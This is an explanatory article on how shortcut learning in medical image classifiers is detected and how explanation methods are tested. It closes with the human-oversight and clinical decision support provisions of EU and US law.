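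Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, which is hard to account for unless the knees contain something the grade misses. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse data explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the improvement to the diversity of the data. These networks may have learned signs that are more common in Black patients' knees, but they may also have learned to recognise race to some extent.

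Nobody knows which features the network used. The researchers published a heatmap of a representative knee and found no indication that the network relied on artefacts in the image. The radiologists' grade and other standard findings accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score. The remaining 27% includes whatever the network detected that radiologists don't routinely record, along with any noise.

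Suppose a developer had asked radiologists to check the network in the usual way. In knees with severe pain and a low grade, the network would often have indicated a serious problem, but a radiologist looking for the familiar signs, such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint, would have found little. She would probably have called the output a mistake and the heatmap implausible.

The study's figures on surgery show how large the apparent error would be. Under one rule the researchers considered, a knee is eligible for replacement if the pain is severe and the radiologists' grade is high, and 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. If the network's score replaced the grade, with the cut-off set so that the same number of knees overall counted as severely damaged, 22% would qualify. At most half of those knees can also have a high grade, so at least half of them would count as false alarms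 if the grade were the reference standard. The network would then appear to be biased towards overdiagnosing Black patients, although measured against the patients' pain, the bias is in the grading scale.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The researchers want other groups to test it on different populations, and they call their analysis of surgery speculative. A patient's own report is the right reference standard for pain, but it can't show whether an operation would help. Researchers would have to follow patients after treatment to find that out.

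### COVID-19 detectors that looked outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported excellent results. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* notes that very few of these models did well in real clinical tests. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that such models could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease.

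Sau and Ng describe how heatmaps helped to expose the problem. Many of the models used parts of the image outside the lungs, such as the label marking an X-ray as taken with a portable machine. Patients who need a portable X-ray are generally sicker, so the label predicts a bad outcome even though it contains no information about what the virus has done to the lungs.

Expert inspection was useful here because a radiologist can reject the model using what she already knows. She knows that the damage she is looking for is in the lungs, what the label means, and why sicker patients have it. Although nobody planted this label, spotting it is the same task as spotting a planted hospital tag.

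Still, developers who produced explanations made mistakes. *Checklist for Responsible Deep Learning Modeling of Medical Images* (Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2021) is a review by radiologists and engineers of 25 COVID-19 imaging studies, all of which included explanations. They found numerous errors in how the studies collected data, built models and constructed explanations, and they attribute typical errors to a poor understanding of radiology.

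Some of the risks were visible in the data before anyone trained a network. Five of the studies used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. If a developer combines these with X-rays of adults with COVID-19, a network can separate the groups by chest size. A heatmap would then probably mark the ribs or the edges of the lungs, and a radiologist who didn't know where the images came from might find that acceptable.

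### Refried beans and knee X-rays

Hill and colleagues (2024) illustrated the problem with an absurd target, training a convolutional network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided eating refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that the network did so with moderate accuracy and that spurious heatmaps accompanied its predictions. Hill and colleagues called for "extraordinary scrutiny" of what such networks appear to find.

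Diet may differ between regions and ethnic groups, and an X-ray can contain traces of who the patient is and where staff took the picture. A network can therefore predict diet better than chance without making a statistical error. The error would be to conclude that beans affect the knee, or that the marked region shows how they do. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* goes a little too far in saying that the task should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding.

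The heatmaps did not help expose this shortcut. The target was so ridiculous that everyone knew the explanation had to be wrong. If the researchers had told an orthopaedic surgeon that the same network predicted early osteoarthritis, she might have found a medical reason for the highlighted areas of the joint.

### Why surprise is not enough

Both the bean network and the pain network detected something in knee X-rays that radiologists can't see. A surgeon has good reason to find pain the more believable target, since damage in a knee can hurt. But she can make that judgement without seeing a heatmap, and it isn't always reliable. According to Korot and colleagues, predicting sex from the retina had been inconceivable to retina specialists, and an expert who dismissed it for that reason would have been wrong.

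Bayes' rule shows what a surprising heatmap can contribute. Suppose that a model has either discovered a real sign of disease that doctors don't know or learned a shortcut. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{discovery} \mid \text{surprise})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{surprise})} = \frac{P(\text{surprise} \mid \text{discovery})}{P(\text{surprise} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{discovery})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

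If 90% of discoveries and 90% of shortcuts produce heatmaps that surprise the expert, the middle fraction is 1, and her surprise does not change the odds. If a shortcut was ten times as likely as a discovery before she looked, it still is afterwards. Suppose instead that shortcuts surprise her only 60% of the time, because some lie where she expects disease. The middle fraction becomes 1.5, and her surprise makes a discovery slightly more likely than before. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but there is no general reason to expect surprise to make a shortcut more likely.

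An expert can say more about a surprising heatmap when she recognises what it marks. If it marks a portable-machine label, she knows how the label got there and why it goes with severe illness. This gives her positive evidence for a shortcut, beyond the absence of a familiar sign. She has no such knowledge about an unfamiliar texture in the bone, or a region of the optic disc that looks normal to her, and can only report that she doesn't understand why it is marked.

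One response is to rely on results instead of explanations. Sau and Ng discuss the argument that insisting on explanations may limit machines to reasoning that people can do. Doctors already use treatments that work in trials for reasons nobody fully understands. Sau and Ng favour a compromise that requires some explanation but not complete understanding. The comparison with treatments is fair for the ECG network for weak pumping, which went through a randomised trial. It is less persuasive for a model tested only on old images from a few hospitals, where a shortcut can go unnoticed.

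### Shortcuts inside the organ

An expert can question a heatmap that highlights the wrong place, but some shortcuts lie where she expects to find disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts, mentions networks that recognised a pneumothorax by the chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to let the trapped air out, so its presence on the X-ray usually means that someone has already diagnosed and treated the patient. Because the tube runs into the chest on the affected side, a coarse heatmap that marked it would also cover some of the area where a radiologist looks for the air, and she could easily approve the explanation.

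In a made-up example, 60 of 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain. A network detects the pneumothorax in all 60 of these, but in only 20 of the 40 without a drain. It therefore detects 80% of cases overall but only half of those in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The heatmaps would look right in most of the cases it detected.

*Mask of Truth* tested for shortcuts by hiding parts of medical images and measuring how well networks still performed. It found strong evidence that networks could rely on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. Performance tests on retinal photographs for glaucoma showed no sign of a shortcut. But the explanations of the glaucoma model had a limitation, because a network can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. The same difficulty applies to anatomical differences between patient groups if those differences lie in the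 area of interest.

The expert's check and the masking test share a serious gap, because neither can show which property of a region the network uses. If a network recognises glaucoma from some incidental property of the optic disc, the heatmap marks the disc, and an ophthalmologist would approve it. Masking, like the deletion tests, misses the problem because hiding the disc makes the network perform worse whether it relies on that property or on real signs of glaucoma.

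Developers who try to remove shortcuts can accidentally make an expert's check of the heatmap uninformative. Several of the COVID-19 studies that Hryniewska and colleagues reviewed kept only the lungs from each image, because the disease doesn't cause lesions outside them. This removes portable-machine labels and similar marks, but it also means that the heatmap can only mark the lungs. A radiologist who checks whether the colour is inside the lungs will therefore always find that it is.

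Shortcuts that affect the whole image remain after this treatment. One collection of CT scans in the review, used by four of the studies, stored the COVID-19 cases as PNG files and the normal cases as JPG files. JPG compression usually leaves faint traces throughout a picture. A network could have separated the two groups by these traces while its heatmap marked the lungs, although the review doesn't establish that any of the networks did. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted the labels for hip fracture. A network that recognised the scanner from the image's texture could find that texture in the hip as easily as anywhere else, and a doctor would see a heatmap on the bone.

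## Tests that do not rest on the expert's opinion

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier reports pneumonia because of a hazy patch in the lung. A radiologist can say whether this sounds reasonable, but anyone can also test the claim. If it is right, the classifier should still report pneumonia when the hospital's marker is missing from the X-ray, and it should stop when someone edits out the patch. If either prediction fails, the claim is wrong, even if it sounded reasonable.

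*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, which must predict the model's output on the kind of images it is meant to cover. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes heatmaps. The paper calls a heatmap a measurement and compares it to the first views of mitochondria under a microscope, which showed striped shapes inside a cell but not their function.

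In their view, a good explanation is open to criticism and hard to vary, meaning that nobody could swap one of its details for another and still predict the output. It shouldn't matter who proposed it. An explanation from a famous pathologist has to pass the same tests as one from a doctoral student, so the pathologist's approval adds no support.

One example is a classifier that learned to tell cows from camels using pictures of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on similar pictures but fails on others. A possible explanation is that the classifier is separating meadows from deserts. This accounts for the failure and predicts that the classifier will label a cow on sand as a camel. A few photographs of cows on sand are enough to test this prediction.

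### Moving a window across a tumour

Schirris and colleagues tried the approach on an openly available model that estimates risk in colorectal cancer from microscope slides of the tumour. The model cuts each slide into square patches about a quarter of a millimetre wide and combines them into one risk score. It can also score a single patch.

The model's developers had already analysed which features were associated with its scores. Schirris and colleagues turned those findings into an explanation in which disorganised, fast-growing tumour tissue and tumour invading fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. A pathologist would have little reason to object, since the features said to raise the score also suggest a worse outlook for the patient, and those said to lower it suggest a better one.

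To test the explanation, the researchers built a slide viewer that shows the model's score for whatever patch the user selects. They looked for places where one type of tissue borders on another, then moved the window in small steps so that a new feature came into view while much of the picture stayed the same:

| Feature entering the window | Predicted effect on the risk score | Observed effect |
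|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher |
| Immune cells (lymphocytes) | Lower | Higher |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher | Higher |

The researchers often found very high scores for glands elsewhere, so the result for glands was not a one-off. These scores could cause errors on slides with a lot of healthy tissue and little tumour. Regions with lymphocytes got low scores in many other places, so the explanation is sometimes right about immune cells. Only the claim about fat held up consistently. In the published example, the score rose from 6 to 11 as more fat cells came into view.

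The two claims that failed are medically sensible, so asking pathologists whether the explanation looked right would probably not have exposed them. But a few examples, in places the researchers picked, can show only that a claim sometimes fails, not how often.

The method also changes more than one thing at a time, because the window has a fixed size and each move removes tissue at one edge while adding new tissue at the other. A score that rises as a gland appears may therefore be rising because something else has disappeared. Moving the window in several directions around the same gland would help to rule this out.

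### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Schirris and colleagues also wanted to compare two explanations numerically over many patches without asking pathologists to annotate them, so they used GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model. GPT-4o first described the tissue in a patch. Given this description and an explanation of the risk model, it then predicted whether the risk model's score was high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The researchers merged the four levels into high and low and compared the predictions with the actual scores.

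Their measure was the AUROC, which is another abbreviation for the AUC. Pick one patch that the risk model scored high and one that it scored low, both at random, and let $r_H$ and $r_L$ be GPT-4o's ratings of them. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_H > r_L) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_H = r_L)$$

With only two possible ratings, the AUROC equals the average of two percentages: the share of high patches that GPT-4o rated high and the share of low patches that it rated low. If these were 70% and 54%, the AUROC would be 0.62. "High" refers only to the risk model's output, not to what happened to the patient, so a perfect explanation would score 1 even if the risk model were useless.

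The researchers compared four explanations. One was deliberately absurd and said that camels raise the score and cows lower it. Another was a single line saying that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it, and a third said the opposite. The last was the detailed explanation from the window experiments. They expected a good explanation to do better on patches with more extreme scores, so they also repeated the test on those alone:

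| Explanation | All 132 patches | 81 patches with clearer scores | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One line, reversed | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| One line | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Detailed | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The reversed explanation did much worse than chance, which shows that GPT-4o was following the text it received instead of relying on its prior knowledge of cancer. The two serious explanations did better than the absurd one, but on the full set the lead was only 0.07, and the reported uncertainty of each figure was 0.05 or more.

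The test could not distinguish the detailed explanation from the one-line explanation. If GPT-4o had followed the texts perfectly, the scores for the one-line explanation and its reverse would have added up to 1 in every column. In the last column they add up to 0.88, so GPT-4o's inconsistency alone can shift the results by more than the 0.02 that separates the detailed and one-line explanations. The detailed explanation also had the highest score in the table, even though it contained the claims about glands and immune cells that the window experiments had contradicted. A good overall score can hide false details if it depends mostly on one part of the explanation, here probably the part about tumour cells.

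The experiment is a proof of concept. The researchers picked the 132 patches by hand from only 15 slides, so many of them probably resemble each other. They tested one risk model on one collection. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes with medical images, so a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that GPT-4o missed the feature. Newer vision-language models may be more accurate, but someone would still have to check that they recognise the tissue correctly.

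A larger problem is that even a perfect judge could not always tell which explanation is correct. If every camel in the pictures stands in a desert, "camels raise the score" and "deserts raise the score" predict the output equally well. Only a picture with one but not the other can show which explanation is right. In medicine such pictures may be rare, so researchers make them by altering real ones.

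### Blurring mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms, which removes fine detail but leaves larger shapes and differences in brightness. If blurring makes a reader worse at finding cancer, the reader was using the fine detail. The test works on both people and networks, and doesn't require anyone to say what they were looking at.

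Ten radiologists read 720 breast examinations, each blurred to one of nine degrees chosen at random, including no blur at all. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, because anyone who had already seen the sharp version might remember it. The networks read every examination at every degree of blur. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' data, the researchers used a statistical model in which the probability of a reader calling a breast malignant is

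$$p = \sigma(b + \mu + \gamma + \nu)$$

Here $b$ stands for the type of lesion, $\mu$ for the particular case, $\gamma$ for the effect of the blur on that type of lesion and $\nu$ for the reader's habits. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If the total is 0 without blur, the probability is 50%, and a blur effect of −1 lowers it to about 27%. The researchers could thus estimate $\gamma$ separately from differences in how cautious the radiologists are.

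The results differed by type of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse, but this doesn't show whether they were using the same features. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks perform worse, so the networks were using fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. When the researchers pooled both types of lesion, the radiologists and the networks seemed to react to blur in much the same way.

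To find out where the detail was, the researchers asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in 120 of the examinations. They then blurred only the inside of these regions, only the outside, or the whole image, and tested the networks on the blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of what the networks used was therefore outside the regions the radiologists had marked. Unlike a low overlap score, this result can't be due to a faulty heatmap.

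The networks may have been right to use this detail, since a feature that radiologists can do without might still be a real sign of cancer. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2020, Makino and colleagues called the detail "spurious", mainly because the radiologists did well without it. In the published version, they say only that people and networks use different features, which is all the evidence supports.

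The networks also did not need the detail that blurring removes to separate malignant from other soft tissue lesions. New networks trained on blurred images did this about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Most of the original networks' trouble with blur therefore arose because their training images were not blurred, rather than because blurring removed information they needed. Tests that alter images generally have this weakness. Retraining is a good way to check for it, but it takes a lot of computation. The finding about soft tissue lesions is also based on only about 30 malignant ones.

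### Letting software find the change

Makino and colleagues had to decide in advance what to remove. Counterfactual images don't require this decision, because software searches for whatever change alters the classifier's output, and people describe the change afterwards.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. (The journal version, from 2023, is called *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.) Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps for consumers. The audit worked like this:

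1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to redraw a photograph of a skin lesion in two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. They designed the training so that the network changed only what affected the classifier's output.
2. They ran both versions through the classifier and discarded any pair that didn't fall on opposite sides of its threshold. Dermatologists also removed images with obvious drawing errors.
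3. Two dermatologists looked at the remaining pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They said which version looked more like a melanoma and wrote down every difference they noticed, in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it pointed.

Before the dermatologists see a pair of images, the researchers have already confirmed that the change between them moves the model's output. The dermatologists only name the change. If the skin around the mole is pinker in one version, a dermatologist writes that down whether or not she thinks pink skin has anything to do with melanoma. Her medical beliefs therefore can't remove a feature from the results, as they can when she rates a heatmap.

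The expert can still miss a change or describe it wrongly. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists use any words they liked instead of a fixed list, but they admit that human bias could hide patterns peculiar to machines. A subtle change might have a large effect on the classifier but rarely appear in the dermatologists' notes, so the number of times they mention a feature doesn't measure how much it matters to the classifier.

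For every classifier, the most common difference between the two versions of an image was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also reacted to the hair, texture and colour of the skin around the lesion. In photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, one version often had a pinker background than the other. Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, rated pinker images as more malignant, while another classifier, DeepDerm, rated them as more benign.

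The researchers then tested the finding about colour without the image-drawing network. They shifted the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images by varying amounts and recorded how each classifier's output changed. The outputs changed as the dermatologists' notes had suggested, and making images pinker lowered DeepDerm's output by up to 0.17. This is strong evidence, because the dermatologists' descriptions led to a correct prediction about new images. It covers only colour, though, because there was no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features, such as an irregular network of pigment, without changing anything else.

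A heatmap would probably not have revealed the effect of colour, because a pink tint covers the whole photograph. Agreement with dermatologists wasn't a good guide to a classifier's accuracy either. When the dermatologists said which version of each pair looked more like a melanoma, their answers matched Scanoma's most often, although other classifiers in the audit were more accurate.

The darker skin in many of the "malignant" versions is harder to interpret. The classifiers could lean towards "malignant" for patients with darker skin, or they could be reacting to poor lighting. The image-drawing network may have changed skin tone and lighting together, because they often look alike in a photograph, and the dermatologists could describe only what they saw. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly. But the two problems need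 different remedies, and the audit doesn't show which one a developer should try.

### One change at a time

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to avoid mixing several changes by altering one attribute at a time. They studied eight predictions from retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye and chest X-rays. Their method, StylEx, uses a trained classifier to guide the training of an image generator, so that the generator's internal settings capture what the classifier responds to. The software raises and lowers each setting in turn and keeps those that most often change the classifier's output by more than 0.15. A panel then sees the same image with one of these settings raised and lowered.

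The panel included a medical specialist, social scientists and engineers. The specialist described what changed in the image, and the whole panel suggested why this might help the classifier. Describing the change resembles the task of DeGrave's dermatologists, but suggesting why it helps relies much more on opinion.

Some attributes were familiar, which suggested that the method worked. For cataracts, the software found the spoke-like opacities that ophthalmologists look for. Other attributes were obviously not signs of disease. Thickening a person's eyeliner in the generated image made the classifier more likely to predict a low haemoglobin level. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same change made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female. The panel concluded that eyeliner was probably a confounder. On chest X-rays, the exposure of the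 image affected whether the classifier called it abnormal, perhaps because exposure varies more on portable X-rays. The use of portable X-rays was also a confounder for many COVID-19 detectors.

The panel was useful here because knowing about makeup and hospital routines is enough to recognise these confounders. Its other suggestions are less certain. For example, on retinal photographs, the classifier was more likely to predict "male" when the blood vessels beneath the retina were easier to see. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so the panel proposed that men and women in this dataset might differ in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

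Something similar happened when the classifier predicted race from chest X-rays. The position of the collarbones influenced its answer, and the panel linked this to portable X-rays, which it expected to be more common among Black patients. But that would have produced the opposite effect. The panel then noted that the training data contained an unusual mix of patients, which might explain the reversal. This may well be right, but the panel hasn't tested its explanation, because it could have explained an effect in either direction. Lang and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses for further research and say that their method can't establish causes.

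Changing one of the image generator's internal settings may change more than one feature of the picture. If two features nearly always occur together in the training images, the generator may not learn separate settings for them. Pushing a setting too far can also produce unrealistic images.

For some attributes, the experts could see the image change but couldn't describe or make sense of it. Those attributes still affected the classifier's output. A method that ends with an expert's description yields no explanation of them, although they may be the furthest from existing medical knowledge.

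### Teaching people the feature

If an explanation names a feature that distinguishes two groups of images, people should be able to learn to recognise it. Researchers can show them the feature and then test them on new cases. Learners can find an explanation convincing and still get the answers wrong, so this test checks more than whether the explanation sounds convincing.

Hospital staff sometimes need to know who made a patient's pacemaker, because each manufacturer's devices need their own programming equipment. In *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify pacemakers and similar devices on chest X-rays. The network named the right manufacturer for 99.6% of 225 test images, while five cardiologists using a published flowchart were right for 62% to 89%.

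Howard and colleagues also made heatmaps. For a device called the AT500, the colour gathered around a circuit-board component that another device, the Advisa, doesn't have. The researchers show readers four X-rays, two of each device, and ask them to find the second Advisa. They then point out the component and ask readers to try again. They write that people find the task easy once they have seen the component.

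The paper doesn't measure this. A reader who guesses has a one in three chance of being right the first time, and the answer has appeared in the paper by the second attempt. But unlike in most medical examples, the component is part of the device, so an engineer could open both models to check for it, and nobody has to worry that it's an accident of how one hospital takes its X-rays.

Delavari and colleagues (2023) applied the teaching test to recognising a patient's sex from retinal photographs, which networks could already do. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) applied it to diagnosing actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer. The retinal task is convenient because ophthalmologists can't do it before the lesson. If they are then reliably right more than half the time, on photographs with equal numbers of men and women, they must have learned something. Doctors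 already diagnose actinic keratosis, so the lesson has to improve on what they could do before.

A comparison group matters in both cases. Suppose doctors score 50% before a lesson on the supposed feature and 65% after it. Another group practises on the same images and learns the correct answers, but is not told about the feature. If this group improves from 50% to 60%, the explanation accounts for only 5 of the 15 points gained, and practice accounts for the rest.

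Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the feature is medically meaningful. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women wear eyeliner and none of 1,000 men do. Haemoglobin is low in 20% of the women, with or without eyeliner, and in 5% of the men. It is then low in 20% of the people with eyeliner and in about 11% (170 of 1,600) of those without it. A student could easily learn to look for eyeliner and would then beat chance on new photographs, even though eyeliner makes no difference among women.

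The lesson also would not show that the network uses the feature. It proves that the feature is visible and goes along with the answer, but an image can contain several such features, and the network may rely on another. To test whether the network uses this one, researchers still have to alter the feature and see whether the output changes.

A failed lesson is just as hard to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, the teaching may have been poor, or the feature may be too faint for people to see. The network may also add up hundreds of tiny differences, none of which would help a person much on its own. The fine texture from which networks could predict race may be a signal of this kind. Developers who accepted only teachable explanations would restrict their models to what people can see, as they would if they aimed for plausibility.

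### Fat next to tumour cells

The tumour adipose feature, in which cancer cells lie among fat cells, is probably the most thoroughly checked feature that people have learned from a model. Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a system to predict survival from routine slides. They sorted the patches of tissue into groups of similar appearance and compared these groups with the system's predictions. The group with tumour and fat had the highest risk score. Its presence in a case was closely associated with the system's prediction for that case, and also helped to predict survival independently of other factors.

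*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, a 2024 review, reports that a later validation study by L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) showed that pathologists could learn to recognise the feature. Pathologists can then look for it under an ordinary microscope, and researchers can compare what they find with how long patients lived, without a specialist first having to agree that the feature makes sense.

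The case is stronger because, according to the same review, another group happened to introduce a very similar feature, SARIFA, in the year that Wulczyn and colleagues published theirs. That group defined SARIFA by what a pathologist can see. A colorectal tumour has it if at least five tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Wulczyn and L'Imperio, later brought the two features together.

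*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis from 2026, reports substantial overlap between the two. It also reports that widespread fat involvement, as measured by the deep learning feature, was associated with a higher risk than a small area of involvement. An accidental marker on a slide would be less likely to show such a gradual relation. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) describes a related feature, with fat and inflammation but fewer tumour cells, found through a different model trained to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Fat was also the only part of the explanation still supported when Schirris and colleagues moved their window across the slides.

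Several kinds of evidence therefore point to the same feature, but they don't explain why it matters. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the fat itself could be a sign of a worse outlook, perhaps linked to obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, or that fat cells could help the cancer progress. The feature also looks much like irregular growth at the edge of the tumour, and that growth may be what affects the outlook. Neither a pathologist nor the network needs the correct explanation to use the feature.

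The feature pathologists learned may differ slightly from the one the model uses. According to the study of lymph nodes, a group of patches sorted by software can contain a variety of shapes, so perhaps no precise definition fits them all. "Tumour cells among fat cells" is a person's summary of such a group, and it can predict survival well while leaving out something the model responds to.

### Other hospitals and patient outcomes

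Testing at other hospitals can expose shortcuts that depend on local habits, such as one hospital's marker. All five classifiers in DeGrave and colleagues' audit performed unsatisfactorily on the one collection of skin photographs that none of them had used in training. This result alone doesn't show that shortcuts were the cause, because that collection also had more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. The audit suggests factors to examine, such as lighting and colour balance.

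A shortcut can also work at other hospitals. Many hospitals use portable X-ray machines, and women in many places wear eyeliner, so a model that relies on either could do well in ten hospitals. Testing in more hospitals helps only if the misleading connection is absent in some of them, or if researchers compare similar patients, for instance by checking whether eyeliner still predicts low haemoglobin among women of the same age.

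Testing against outcomes such as survival addresses a different weakness, that a panel of experts may share a mistaken belief. Whether a patient was alive five years later doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the slide. But treatment affects survival, and doctors choose the treatment partly from what they know about the tumour. Wulczyn and colleagues say they could not easily control for this confounder because they used records of past patients. The 2026 meta-analysis has the same limitation, since every study in it was retrospective. A study that followed new patients, and defined and recorded the feature before anyone knew their outcomes, would give stronger evidence.

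These checks work best when researchers apply them to the named feature as well as the model. A model can be accurate at a second hospital for reasons unrelated to its explanation. If pathologists at that hospital record whether tumour cells touch fat, and patients whose tumour cells do so have shorter survival, the feature has passed the test. Pathologists can then judge this sign from evidence, as they do the older ones. Their approval of a heatmap that marks it will mean more than it would have before 2021, when they might have thought a red patch of fat at the edge of a tumour was a mistake.

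## What rules and guidelines ask experts to check

European and US law both depend on health professionals to interpret a model's output. In the EU, developers of high-risk systems must equip the people overseeing those systems to do this. In the US, some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if a professional can independently review the basis of its advice. Neither law requires a model's heatmaps to pass a doctor's review, but both depend on doctors to notice when something is wrong.

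### Interpreting the output under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that users, in this case hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's online copy of the text, *Article 14*, developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and can't do, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article mentions tools for interpreting the output, which could include heatmaps, but it doesn't require heatmaps or set a test for whether they are faithful.

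*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the purpose of human oversight, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements on, for example, data, accuracy and robustness. The doctor is therefore partly there to catch problems that the tests missed, such as a model's use of a shortcut that also works on the test images.

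Article 14 presupposes a reviewer who can tell a good output from a bad one. It leaves her to decide when not to use the system, but provides no method for making that decision if the model is usually better than she is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a radiologist and a classifier disagree on 100 X-rays, each either normal or abnormal, and that the classifier is right about 70 of them. Always deferring to the classifier gives 70 correct final answers, and always overriding it gives 30. To improve on deferring, she has to be right in more than half of the cases she overrides. If she overrides 20 of the classifier's 30 mistakes and only 10 of its 70 correct answers, the total rises to 80. An explanation is useful for oversight only if it helps her choose which cases to override.

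Knowing about automation bias won't tell a radiologist which of an AI system's labels are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce. It criticises the Act's focus on developers, because the bias also depends on how the system is designed and where people use it. For example, a radiologist with 80 X-rays left at the end of a shift may know about automation bias and still accept the next label without looking closely.

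These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amends the AI Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, lists medical devices in the second group and gives their previous date as 2 August 2027.

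Articles 13 and 14 may not apply to an X-ray classifier in their present form in 2028. The amendment's preamble provides for the Commission to limit specific requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points to a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the rules on medical devices the primary framework.

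### The US exemption for advice that a professional can review

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from diagnostic or measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
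3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026 that made only a minor correction to the 6 January version. In a public briefing that March (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), FDA officials stressed that the criteria in the law had not changed. The agency did change its policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

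A medical image classifier fails the first criterion, whatever explanation comes with it. The type of input decides the matter, and the FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. It interprets "medical image" broadly, to include pathology slides, dermatology photographs and even pictures that nobody took for a medical purpose, if the software analyses them for one. ECG tracings count as patterns, so a network that reads them fails too. These examples from the guidance show where the line runs:

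| Software | Exempt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines and shows how the patient matches them | Yes | The professional can check the guidelines and the match |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram from the radiologist's report and other records, but doesn't disclose what influenced the advice | No | She can't review the basis (criterion 4) |
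| Looks for signs of stroke or sepsis in a patient's records and raises an alarm | No | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision (criteria 3 and 4) |
| Highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity | No | It analyses a medical image (criterion 1, among others) |

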